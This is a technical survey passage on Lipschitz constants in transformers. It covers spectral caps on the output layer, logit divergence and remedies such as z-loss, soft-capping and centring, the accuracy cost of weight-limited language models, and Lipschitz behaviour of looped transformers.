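Let σ_max(E) be the spectral norm of E. If the hidden vector moves by a distance δ, the logits move by at most σ_max(E)·δ. By the composition rule, the Lipschitz bound for the whole network is σ_max(E) times the bound for everything below this layer.

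The same number limits the gradient. Let t be the vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p − t with respect to the logits and Eᵀ(p − t) with respect to h. If the model gives the correct token a probability of q, then that token's entry in p − t is q − 1, and the other entries are non-negative and add up to 1 − q. The length of p − t is therefore at most √2(1 − q), which gives

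‖Eᵀ(p − t)‖ ≤ √2 · σ_max(E) · (1 − q) ≤ √2 · σ_max(E).

When σ_max(E) = 7, the gradient entering the layers below has norm at most 9.9 for a token the model gets completely wrong, and at most 0.1 for a token to which it gives 99% probability.

A cap on E limits the gradient only at its source, and the layers below can still magnify it. Multiplying an unbounded function by a fixed nonzero factor leaves it unbounded. In the example with the tokens (0, R, −R), a final matrix with norm 0.01 makes the sensitivity of attention a hundred times smaller, but that sensitivity still grows like R².

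Training can also undo the cap by increasing the norm of h, as it can with scaled residual branches. Normalising h just before this layer, as most language models do, doesn't prevent this, because the normalisation's learned gain can grow.

### The part that all output vectors share

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the spectral norm of E does not account for this. Suppose all 50,000 rows of E are the same vector of length 1. For any h, the logits are then all equal and the model gives every token a probability of 1/50,000. Its predictions have no sensitivity to h, even though σ_max(E) is √50,000, or about 224.

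More generally, let μ be the average of the output vectors. It adds the same amount, μ·h, to every logit, so it doesn't affect any prediction, but it makes σ_max(E) at least √V‖μ‖. If the average has length 0.1, the spectral norm is at least 22.

The shared part μ also drops out of the gradient. If E′ is E with μ subtracted from every row, then E′ᵀ(p − t) = Eᵀ(p − t), because the entries of p − t sum to zero. The gradient bound therefore holds with σ_max(E′) in place of σ_max(E), and σ_max(E′) is never larger.

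μ-centring subtracts μ from every row after each training step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) introduced it as a remedy for logits that grow out of control, and shows that it does not change the standard deviation of the logits, the probabilities, the loss or the gradients.

Centring the matrix first would make any cap on this layer less harmful. Suppose the centred matrix has a spectral norm of 7 and the part shared by all logits raises it to 70. Spectral normalisation down to 7 would then divide the whole matrix by 10, which would also shrink the differences between logits that determine the prediction. Capping only the singular values above 7 would mostly remove the shared part. If we centre the matrix first, its norm is already 7 and no cap is necessary.

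Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MuonIO*, argue that the spectral norm is also the wrong measure for changes to this layer during training. They measure the effect of a change by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If training changes E by ΔE, the total variation is at most

½ · (length of the longest row of ΔE) · ‖h‖,

and they prove that no factor smaller than ½ would work. The proof uses the same pair of norms as Emadi's analysis of attention weights.

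Adding the same vector to every row can change the bound based on the longest row, although it does not change the softmax output. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the bound can use the distances between rows instead. If h moves by a distance δ, the total variation distance between the old and new predictions is at most ¼ times δ times the largest distance between any two rows. This bound is zero when all rows are identical, as it should be.

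MuonIO uses the row norm to choose the direction of each update, dividing every row of the averaged gradient by its length, but it does not limit E itself. In language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, it gave a better validation perplexity than Muon with AdamW on the embeddings and the final prediction layer. It also halved the optimiser's memory for those two layers.

### The cost in confidence

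A cap on E limits how confident the model can be. The gap between the logits of tokens i and j is the dot product of h with the difference between their output vectors, so it is at most

√2 · σ_max(E) · ‖h‖.

To give 99% to one of 50,000 tokens when the others have equal logits, the model must give that token a lead of log(99 × 49,999), or about 15.4. The shortest z that does this puts the token at about 15.4 and the rest near zero, so σ_max(E)·‖h‖ must be at least 15.4. The gap formula gives a weaker bound of 15.4/√2, or 10.9, because the largest gap for a given length of z occurs when one token is at +a, another is at −a and the rest are at zero. The winner then leads most tokens by only a.

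That is easy to meet for one token. If d = 1,024 and the final normalisation has a gain of 1, ‖h‖ is at most 32, and σ_max(E) = 0.48 is enough. It is harder to meet for every token in the vocabulary, because each centred output vector then needs a length of at least 0.48. The squared lengths of all the rows add up to the sum of the squared singular values, and E has only 1,024 of those. The largest must therefore be at least

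0.48 × √(50,000/1,024) ≈ 3.4.

With σ_max(E) = 1, the output vectors have a root-mean-square length of at most 0.14. A token with an output vector of average length then has a logit of at most about 4.6, which gives it a probability of at most about 0.2% if the other logits are near zero. Common tokens can have longer vectors, so the bound would mostly affect rare tokens.

These figures depend on which norm we use for the matrix. Newhouse and colleagues cap the norm in the root-mean-square sense, and a cap of 1 on a 50,000 × 1,024 matrix allows a spectral norm of about 7. That is enough to give any token 99% probability, provided h points in the right direction.

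### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing all logits by 8 divides the network's Lipschitz constant by 8 and never changes which token has the highest logit, but it does change the probabilities. If the highest logit exceeds the others by 15.4, the division reduces that gap to 1.9, and that token's probability falls from 99% to 0.014%.

Newhouse and colleagues cite the general version of this point, that any classifier with Lipschitz constant L becomes 1-Lipschitz if we divide its logits by L. We therefore learn little about a classifier from a small constant alone. Its resistance to small changes in the input depends on the ratio between the logit gap and the constant. The input must move by at least g/(√2·L) to overturn a logit gap of g. For g = 15.4 and L = 10, this distance is 1.09, and it stays the same if we divide both numbers by 10.

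The training loss, however, depends on the probabilities. In the example, dividing by 8 raises the loss on a correctly predicted token from 0.01 to 8.9. A model with tight limits on its weights may therefore need a multiplier to assign high probabilities. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer with a cap of 1 on every weight matrix multiplies its final logits by a fixed scale of 8. The whole model has a Lipschitz bound of 10, so removing the scale after training would lower the bound to about 1.25 without changing any top prediction or the 21% accuracy.

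The scale also multiplies the gradient that enters the rest of the network by 8. Newhouse and colleagues chose the scale by trying different values, and they list the lack of a principled way to choose it as a limitation.

### Limits on this layer alone

Hardly any published work caps the spectral norm of the final prediction layer alone in a transformer. The closest method is NormHead, which normalises the layer's weight matrix before using it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling language models, explains that they adopted NormHead because the size of this layer's output often became unstable in early experiments, particularly during loss spikes. Ling models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks and are less stable to train. The report says NormHead significantly improved stability but gives no figures.

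The formula in *Every FLOP Counts* divides the matrix by ‖W‖₂, which for a matrix normally means the spectral norm, but the text calls the operation L2 normalisation, which commonly means dividing each row by its own length. Dividing by the spectral norm makes σ_max exactly 1 and reduces confidence as described above. Normalising each row gives every output vector length 1, which limits the size of every logit to ‖h‖ but leaves σ_max anywhere between 7 and 224 for 50,000 tokens and d = 1,024. The shared part can then still grow until all rows are the same.

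*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) identifies the final prediction layer as the source of most of the total gradient norm and as the least stable layer, because most tokens appear rarely. It compares two 1-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens with the same settings, one with NormHead and one without. The NormHead model had a higher average benchmark score throughout training. Its gradient norm was also higher, but after a quick initial rise it drifted upward more slowly. Neither run diverged, so the comparison is evidence that NormHead helps performance, but only weak evidence that it prevents failures.

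Other methods limit this layer along with many others or leave it out. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) applies σReparam to all linear layers in the transformer block to control the size of their outputs and of the logits. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, clip the singular values of linear modules after each AdamW step. Neither paper isolates the effect of limiting the final layer.

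### One normalised layer in reinforcement learning

The best evidence on normalising a single layer comes from game-playing agents. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action from the screen image. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) capped the spectral norm of the second-to-last layer at 1. This layer usually has the most weights, but it is not the final prediction layer.

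The table gives scores on 54 Atari games, where 100 is human performance. DQN is the basic agent. C51 predicts the whole distribution of future rewards, and Rainbow adds several other improvements to C51.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | 358 | 119 |
| DQN with Adam, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| Rainbow | 855 | 227 |
| C51, one layer normalised | 1,073 | 248 |

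Normalising one layer doubled the basic agent's mean score and raised C51's score above Rainbow's, with no new tuning. Normalising all layers made the agents worse. Gogianu and colleagues point out that the correct values are not smooth, because a move can lose the game even if the same move an instant earlier would have made no difference.

They then tested whether a smaller Lipschitz constant explained the gain and found that it mostly did not. They trained 2,400 agents on simplified Atari games and measured the largest local sensitivity over 100,000 game states for each combination of game, network and normalised layers. Normalised networks with more than three layers were often no smoother than unnormalised ones. The link between smoothness and score was strong in Space Invaders and absent in Breakout.

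The choice of which layer to normalise matters little to the function because ReLU(x/ρ) = ReLU(x)/ρ for positive ρ. In a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing any one weight matrix by ρ therefore divides the network's output by ρ. Normalising a single layer only rescales the output, and the unnormalised layers can grow to compensate. Gogianu and colleagues found that dividing the output by the layer's spectral norm gave about the same scores as normalising the layer.

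They went a step further and left the network's function alone, dividing only the gradients by ρ before Adam used them. This was also enough to recover the gain. Adam divides each weight's average gradient m by its typical size s plus a small constant ε, so dividing the gradients by ρ has the same effect as multiplying ε by ρ:

(m/ρ) / (s/ρ + ε) = m / (s + ρε).

If m, s and ε are all 0.001, the ratio is 0.5, and with ρ = 9 it falls to 0.1. As the weights grow during training, ρ grows too and Adam takes smaller steps for weights with small gradients.

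The gradient version helped even when it used the spectral norms of all hidden layers, whereas agents with all those layers normalised failed to train. This is strong evidence that the benefit in these agents came from better optimisation steps, and that limiting the function itself did harm. The result may not carry over to language models, whose training data do not change as the model improves.

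### A Lipschitz-controlled head in ROAD

In image generation, "head" can mean a whole network. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trains a one-step image generator using a critic that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The critic consists of a frozen image encoder followed by several small transformers, called heads, each ending in a layer that produces one logit per image patch.

They limit these transformers in three ways:

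- Spectral normalisation keeps the norm of every learned matrix at 1 or less, including the last layer that produces the logits.
- Attention compares queries and keys by cosine similarity, with an upper limit on the scale of the scores.
- Each residual branch has a learned scale that starts at 1 divided by the number of blocks.

The next table compares critics with different heads. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better.

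| Head | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 24.8 million | 19.02 |
| Larger convolutional | 54.8 million | 21.52 |
| Transformer without limits | 54.4 million | collapsed |
| Transformer with limits | 54.3 million | 14.54 |

The comparison between the two transformers shows that the limits together made training possible, but not which of them mattered. No experiment limits only the last layer. The Lipschitz guarantee holds only where queries and keys stay above some minimum length, because cosine similarity is very sensitive for vectors near zero.

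Two further changes lowered the FID to 11.03. One of them, a penalty on local sensitivity, shows that it matters how the loss uses the logits. The usual penalty acts on the gradient of the average logit, which can be zero even when every logit is very sensitive. Li and colleagues penalise the gradient of each logit instead, which improved the FID from 12.08 to 11.03. The softmax in a language model does not depend on the average logit, but this critic applies a separate loss to every logit, so both the average and the differences between logits matter.

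### Why logits blow up

Language-model developers usually worry about the size of the logits, not the Lipschitz constant of the layer that produces them. Output logit divergence, in which the logits grow too large, often appears late in training. Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute it mainly to growth in the shared part of the output vectors, which has no effect on predictions in exact arithmetic.

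The growth comes from Adam. For one training example, the gradient with respect to E is (p − t)hᵀ. The entries of p − t add up to zero, so every column of this matrix does too. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore never moves the average output vector. Adam divides each entry by its own typical size, which depends on how common the token is. Suppose three tokens have gradients of −0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 in one column, which add up to zero. If their typical sizes are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01, Adam turns them into −1, 1 and 4, which add up to 4, so the average moves.

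The drift becomes harmful when the computer rounds the logits. If one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have 128, the first should have a probability of 14.2%. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only whole numbers, so it rounds 128.5 to 128 and the probability falls to 9.1%. Subtracting 128 from every logit before rounding avoids the error, because the format represents 0.5 and 0 exactly.

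Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether such rounding errors cause training to fail. They studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for a long time before its loss rises and never recovers. Their models had 28 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered efficient for that size, at a peak learning rate of 0.1. The only difference between the runs was the precision of the final prediction layer:

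- With weights and calculations in bfloat16, training failed earliest.
- With 32-bit weights and bfloat16 calculations, the standard setting, it failed later.
- With everything in 32 bits, all five runs remained stable.

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs. As with the 16-bit attention failure in the GPT-2-style model, the settings differ only in rounding, so neither σ_max(E) nor the size of the logits alone explains the outcome, but rounding error does. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden vectors, and the difference from the original logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

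A spectral cap on E should also prevent the drift. If E has a norm of at most 1 in the root-mean-square sense and h has a root-mean-square size of at most 1, the average logit cannot exceed 1. Neither Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues nor Stollenwerk and colleagues include such a cap in their comparisons.

### z-loss, soft-capping and centring

Developers instead use several methods that control the logits more directly. The most common is z-loss, which Google researchers introduced while training the PaLM language model. It adds the penalty

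0.0001 · (log Z)², where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Z-loss pulls log Z towards zero, which the model can achieve without changing its predictions by lowering all logits equally. Lowering all 50,000 logits from 100 to 0, for example, reduces log Z from about 111 to 11 and the penalty from 1.2 to 0.01. Z-loss does not limit the gaps between logits, because Z depends mainly on the largest ones. With one logit at 0 and the rest at −1,000, log Z and the penalty are both zero. Stollenwerk and colleagues also point out that z-loss does not stop a single logit from falling towards minus infinity.

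Soft-capping replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c). The Gemma 2 models use it with c = 30, which keeps every logit between −30 and 30 and every gap below 60. It does not lower the Lipschitz constant, because the function's slope is 1 at zero, so the layer's local sensitivity at h = 0 is still σ_max(E). Unlike with the other methods, adding the same constant to every logit changes the output probabilities. For example, logits of 100 and 95 become 29.92 and 29.89, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 0.03 and the two tokens get almost equal probability. This encourages the model to keep its logits near zero during training.

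Centring removes all of the shared part after each step. A softer version, μ-loss, adds 0.0001·‖μ‖² to the loss. Stollenwerk and colleagues compared these methods in models with 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained on 13 billion tokens at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The table shows learning rate sensitivity, which is the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the loss at the best learning rate, with the loss of diverged runs capped at the initial loss. The scores are averaged over the five model sizes, for models that learn input and output vectors separately.

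| Method | What it changes | Fixed limit on the logit gap | Learning rate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | no | 0.39 |
| Weight decay | E | no | 0.24 |
| z-loss | the loss | no | 0.11 |
| Soft-capping | the logits | 60 | 0.043 |
| Centring | E | no | 0.042 |
| μ-loss | the loss | no | 0.038 |

The last three are too close to rank, as Stollenwerk and colleagues acknowledge, but all three are clearly better than z-loss, which still diverged occasionally at high learning rates. Centring matches soft-capping without limiting any gap between logits, so in these models, removing a component that doesn't affect the predictions was enough to prevent most failures. Lipschitz constants can't explain this, because centring leaves the sensitivity of the probabilities unchanged.

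Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues propose training this layer with momentum gradient descent and the rest of the model with AdamW to remove the cause of the drift. In their 28-million-parameter models, this method, z-loss and centring each prevented the time-bomb spikes in all five runs and kept the rounding error small. All three add less overhead than computing the layer in 32 bits, which is much slower and doubles the memory for the logits.

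Rounding of a shared shift is probably not the only danger. In models with 404 million parameters, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues raised Adam's momentum setting for this layer to 0.99, which improved the loss, and then added centring or z-loss. Both combinations still diverged at the highest learning rate, 0.3, while momentum gradient descent remained stable. Centring controls only the average output vector, so differences between output vectors, which affect the predictions, can still grow. A limit on σ_max(E′) might help here, but the experiment does not show whether such growth caused the failures.

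All these experiments induce instability in small models by using learning rates far above normal. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models under ordinary conditions.

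## What a small Lipschitz constant costs

Strict limits on a transformer's weights make it less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues trained one design under limits of different strictness and computed a Lipschitz bound for each trained model. Their smallest bound for a model of web text was 10, and that model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. The weight-limited model that matched the ordinary one's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

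### A transformer built from Lipschitz parts

The web-text model has 12 layers and so 24 residual blocks, each of which averages its input with the output of its branch. Besides removing all normalisation, Newhouse and colleagues changed several parts:

- The original activation function was the square of ReLU, whose slope grows without limit. They replaced it with GELU divided by 1.1289, which is GELU's steepest slope, so the new function has a constant of 1.
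- They multiplied the output of attention by ⅓, which cancels the bound of 3 that self-attention has when all norms are 1.
- They kept every token embedding at a root-mean-square size of 1 and started every weight matrix as an orthogonal one.

Capping the norm of every weight matrix at 1 keeps the Lipschitz constant of each branch, and of the whole stack, at or below 1. Only the multiplier of 8 on the final logits raises the bound above 1, so it should be 8. The reported bound is 10, probably because two rounds of power iteration let the norms exceed the cap by around 10%.

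### Computing the bound layer by layer

With looser caps, hidden vectors can grow, which makes attention more sensitive. The algorithm therefore tracks a limit R on the size of any token's vector and a Lipschitz bound K for the part of the network covered so far. Both start at 1. Each branch has weight α = 1/24.

For a feed-forward block, the rules are

R_new = (1 − α) R + α ‖W_out‖ ‖W_in‖ R / 1.1289

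K_new = (1 − α) K + α ‖W_out‖ ‖W_in‖ K.

The published formula for K also divides by 1.1289, but this counts the rescaling of GELU twice, because GELU/1.1289 already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The division in the formula for R is correct, since GELU never makes a number larger in absolute value. Correcting the mistake raises the bound for 12 feed-forward blocks by a factor of at most 1.1289¹², or about 4.3. That hardly matters for the bound of 10²⁶⁴, and the correction raises the bound of 10 by only about 6%.

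For an attention block, the rules are

R_new = (1 − α) R + (α/3) ‖W_out‖ ‖W_V‖ R

K_new = (1 − α) K + α L K,

where L = ⅓ ‖W_out‖ (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖) · max(1, v · max(q, k)).

Here q = ‖W_Q‖R bounds the size of the queries, and k and v bound the keys and values in the same way. The 1 in the maximum comes from the value path and v · max(q, k) from the weight path, as in Emadi's bound for a head.

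These rules assume that attention divides its scores by the number of entries in a query vector. For other scalings, the paper gives a simplified formula. Its bound is valid but loose when the scores are larger than they would be under this division, and it can be too small when they are smaller.

The table applies the corrected rules to a network in which every matrix has a norm of exactly 16. It leaves out the final prediction layer.

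| Layers | Limit on token size | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 2 | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷⁷ |
| 12 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷⁵ |

The result is close to the 10²⁶⁴ that Newhouse and colleagues report for this cap. The limit on token size grows exponentially with depth, and every attention block multiplies K by roughly R², so the exponent of the bound grows with the square of the depth. If the token size stayed at 1, the bound for the same 12 layers would be about 10⁵⁴.

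### Accuracy under each limit

All the models in the next table have about 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly on held-out web text.

| Model | Cap | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 37.4% | 3.491 | 1,464 |
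| LipsFormer design | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

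The Modula baseline is named after the software library that implements the modular norm. For the LipsFormer row, Newhouse and colleagues trained their own version of that design with Muon, which gave a better result than AdamW, and computed the bound from the final weights.

A cap of 1 raises the loss from 3.28 to 5.05 and the perplexity from about 27 to about 156. With a cap of 8, the best model is 2.9 percentage points behind the ordinary transformer on the same amount of text. The model in the last row matches the ordinary transformer, but it trained on 2.8 billion tokens, four times as many. An older public recipe needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss, so 2.8 billion is not unusually many. The table has no model with a cap of 16 trained on 0.7 billion tokens, so we can't tell how much of the final improvement came from the looser cap and how much from the extra text.

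Among the capped models, accuracy tracks the norm cap more closely than the bound. The LipsFormer design has a bound 10²⁰ times larger than the soft-capped model's and is 6 points less accurate. A factor of 10²⁰ means little here, because raising every norm from 8 to 8.8 in the algorithm multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁶. Small differences in how exactly each method holds its cap could therefore account for much of the spread in bounds, from 10¹⁰⁵ to 10¹³⁴.

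Small bounds hurt performance much less on a small task. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 2 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. With a bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline. The best loss in their search was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02. The baseline used a different optimiser, and they caution that it may not have been well tuned, so the comparison doesn't show that the bound helped. If their code contains the error in the feed-forward formula, the bound of 2 could be closer to 2.3.

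Depth probably explains part of the contrast with web text, since three layers compound far less than twelve. Web text also has a much larger vocabulary and more varied content.

These seem to be the largest language models trained with an enforced bound on the whole network and no normalisation. Later work has constrained larger models or reported gains without providing such a bound. Jia and colleagues found that a Lipschitz-constrained optimiser helped language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of human ones. In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, Pethick (2026) derived weight limits from the Lipschitz constants of individual blocks and trained a small language model faster than Muon did. Pethick found that SwiGLU, the feed-forward design in many current models, needs limits on both the spectral norm and the row lengths of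 its gate and value matrices. Pethick's design still needs normalisation before SwiGLU and attention. Neither result measures how much performance is lost with a small bound on the whole network.

### How loose the bounds are

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ allows for tokens that the model never produces. In a network with every norm at 16, the algorithm's rules allow a token entering the last attention block to have a size of about 10¹⁸, but the trained model's largest activation was 160.

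For inputs that keep the root-mean-square size of every token entering attention at or below 160, the bound for such a network falls from 10²⁷⁵ to about 10¹⁰⁷. Most of the reduction comes from stopping the growth of R. The bound is still useless because it multiplies the worst cases of all 24 blocks, which rarely occur together.

Small activations don't require a small Lipschitz bound. The Modula baseline is an ordinary transformer with no bound, and its largest activation was 1,464, about a hundred times smaller than the 148,480 of the other ordinary transformer in the table. The LipsFormer design had no enforced limits and reached only 61. The comparison with 148,480 is therefore less informative than it looks.

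Small activations also don't imply low sensitivity, as the example of sin(1000x) showed. Testing how loose the bound is would require measuring local sensitivity on real text, which Newhouse and colleagues do not report. Kim and colleagues made the related point that proving a function is Lipschitz may not help without a tight bound, because the constant may be too large to be useful.

Individual parts can come close to their own worst cases. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) perturbed the attention scores of two language models and measured the ratio of the change in the softmax output to the change in the scores, which has a theoretical maximum of 0.5. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the largest ratios were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. The looseness therefore comes mainly from combining the parts, because each can reach its maximum at a different input or in a different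 direction.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe several ways in which this happens even in simple networks. One is a neuron that never switches on. For example, take

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 10⁶, but the actual Lipschitz constant is 0. Since y is never negative, the input to the second ReLU is never positive, so z is always zero.

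The scaling of the weights can also loosen the product bound. In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can make the product of norms almost 1,000 times larger. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling in a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method that solves an optimisation problem over whole layers reached 17.88 in almost five minutes.

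Bias terms also matter because they determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same input or at different ones, but the product of norms does not depend on them.

Kuang and colleagues cite earlier studies of networks trained without constraints, which found product bounds between a hundred and more than 10²⁰ times too large. But they show that training against the product bound itself can work well. They replaced ReLU with the pair (cos x, sin x), whose slopes, −sin x and cos x, are never both zero because their squares always add up to 1. They also trained the scales of the neurons so that the optimiser could remove the looseness those scales cause. For most of the limits they tested, their classifiers had a lower loss than four methods designed around tighter bounds. The classifiers were not transformers, but the result suggests that some of the looseness in a trained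 network is avoidable.

### Is the function itself too steep?

There is a good argument that predicting text does not require a steep function, because a language model only receives embeddings from a fixed table. If it did require one, a small Lipschitz constant would hurt performance in any design.

Suppose the embeddings have size 1 and point in unrelated directions, so that two different tokens are √2 apart. Replacing one token in the context may need to change the prediction from 99% on one word to 99% on another. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one logit must fall by about 15.4 and another must rise by the same amount. The logit vector then changes by 21.8 in Euclidean length, but only by about 0.1 in root-mean-square size, because the other 49,998 logits do not change. The network therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, on real inputs.

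A function like this also exists on inputs that are not real text. By Kirszbraun's theorem, a function defined on part of a Euclidean space extends to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant. The theorem applies here if we measure the input in the Frobenius norm. Newhouse and colleagues use the max-token norm, and converting to it multiplies the constant by at most √n, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens. The constant is then at most about 2.2, well below 10.

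So a bound of 10 does not rule out confident and accurate predictions. But the argument shows only that a suitable function exists, and that function could be a giant lookup table. Nothing guarantees that a transformer of reasonable size can represent the function or that training would find it. The required constant also rises if a model needs some embeddings to be very close together.

The lost accuracy more likely comes from the way the network keeps its bound. With every norm at 1 and scores divided by d_k, attention can't give much weight to any one of a thousand tokens. Each branch can also replace only 1/24 of the hidden vector, with a vector of size at most 1. These limits restrict the network at every layer, even where the final function would not have been steep. Loosening them improves accuracy quickly but makes the computed bound meaningless.

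### What approximation theory proves

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) proves that a Lipschitz transformer can, in principle, approximate any function that satisfies the same Lipschitz limits. The transformer predicts from a query token x and a context, which the paper treats as a probability distribution over tokens so that the result holds for any number of tokens.

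The feed-forward block in this design computes

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ at most 2/‖W‖².

If x is a single number, the slope of this function is 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − τw² where it is on. The condition on τ keeps the slope between −1 and 1, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Unlike an ordinary residual block, it subtracts the branch and uses the same matrix twice.

The attention block works similarly. It computes

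x − η Σⱼ pⱼ A yⱼ,

where the yⱼ are the context tokens, the weights pⱼ come from a softmax of the scores xᵀAyⱼ, and the matrix A also produces the values. For a single number, the slope with respect to x is 1 minus η times the variance of the values under the attention weights. That variance is what makes ordinary dot-product attention unbounded. Here the block subtracts it, and choosing η no larger than 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖² keeps the slope between −1 and 1.

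The theorem covers target functions that output a single number, change by at most 1 per unit change in the query, and change by at most C per unit change in the context. The distance between contexts is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into the other. If the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, for every ε > 0 there is a transformer in the class that obeys both limits and is within ε of the target at every input.

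The proof first builds networks that match the target at any two chosen inputs, then combines them by taking maxima and minima, which can't raise the Lipschitz constant. The result is limited to one output number because there is no natural maximum of two vectors. The proof therefore does not extend to a language model with thousands of logits.

The condition on the target is essential. If the target is 3x for x between −1 and 1, the best function with constant 1 is x, which is off by 2 at the ends. Rescaling the network's output by 3 would fix this but would raise the constant to 3. Rescaling does not help with a target that jumps, because every continuous function is off by at least half the height of the jump somewhere near it.

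The theorem of Furuya and colleagues also doesn't guarantee a small computed bound for the approximating network. Their definition of the network class doesn't limit the norms of the first matrix, which embeds the tokens, or the last vector, which produces the output. It instead requires each network's overall function to satisfy the limits. A layer-by-layer calculation could therefore give a bound far above 1, even though the network's actual constant is at most 1.

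The theorem gives no network sizes, so a useful approximation might need an impractically large network. The step size η also depends on the range of inputs to each layer, which Furuya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate. The result supports the view that Lipschitz limits need not prevent accurate prediction, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they would sacrifice at 145 million parameters.

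### What a small constant buys

The best-documented benefit of a small constant is resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input. Newhouse and colleagues compared two three-layer networks with the same accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8.

On 2,000 test images, the capped network stayed more accurate than the ordinary network as the attacks became stronger, and its average confidence in the correct class fell slowly. The ordinary network was more confident on unaltered images, but its confidence fell sharply under attack.

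The bounds are in the root-mean-square norm. An image has 3,072 numbers and the output has 10, so a bound of 15.2 corresponds to 15.2 × √(10/3,072), or about 0.87, in the Euclidean norm. An attacker must therefore move the image by a Euclidean distance of at least 1.6 to overturn a gap of 2 between the top two logits. For the ordinary network, the guaranteed distance is 0.003, although the distance actually needed may be far greater.

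This compares only one pair of networks, which were trained with different optimisers and have low accuracy for this dataset. The result agrees with the theory and with earlier work on robustness, but it is weak evidence about language models, where an attacker usually replaces whole tokens instead of slightly changing their embeddings.

### Repeating one block

Looped transformers apply the same block many times, which saves parameters and lets a model spend more computation on harder problems. A small Lipschitz constant affects them most, because its effects compound with every repetition. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, then 100 repetitions shrink the difference between any two starting states to less than 0.003% of its original size. The state converges to the same point from any starting state, so if the input enters only as the starting state, the network produces the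 same output for every input.

A block that isn't a contraction can have several resting points, but this only slightly helps it preserve information about the input. For example, repeatedly applying tanh(2x) takes every positive starting number to about 0.96 and every negative one to about −0.96, so the result depends only on the sign of the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a looped network that receives its input only at the start has isolated resting points for almost all weights. The input can then only select one of these points. The paper also shows that if the state converges to a stable resting point, the derivative of the final state with respect to the input shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. Training therefore gets almost no signal about how the answer should depend on the input.

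Feeding the input back in at every repetition avoids the problem. Take the loop

x_new = 0.5x + u,

where u is the input. The loop is a contraction and forgets its starting state, but it settles at 2u, which still depends on the input. For a general loop f(x, u) that settles at a stable point x*, Labovich proves that the final state changes with the input at the rate

(I − ∂f/∂x)⁻¹ ∂f/∂u,

evaluated at x*. In the example this is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The rate need not be zero, and it approaches a fixed value as the number of loops grows.

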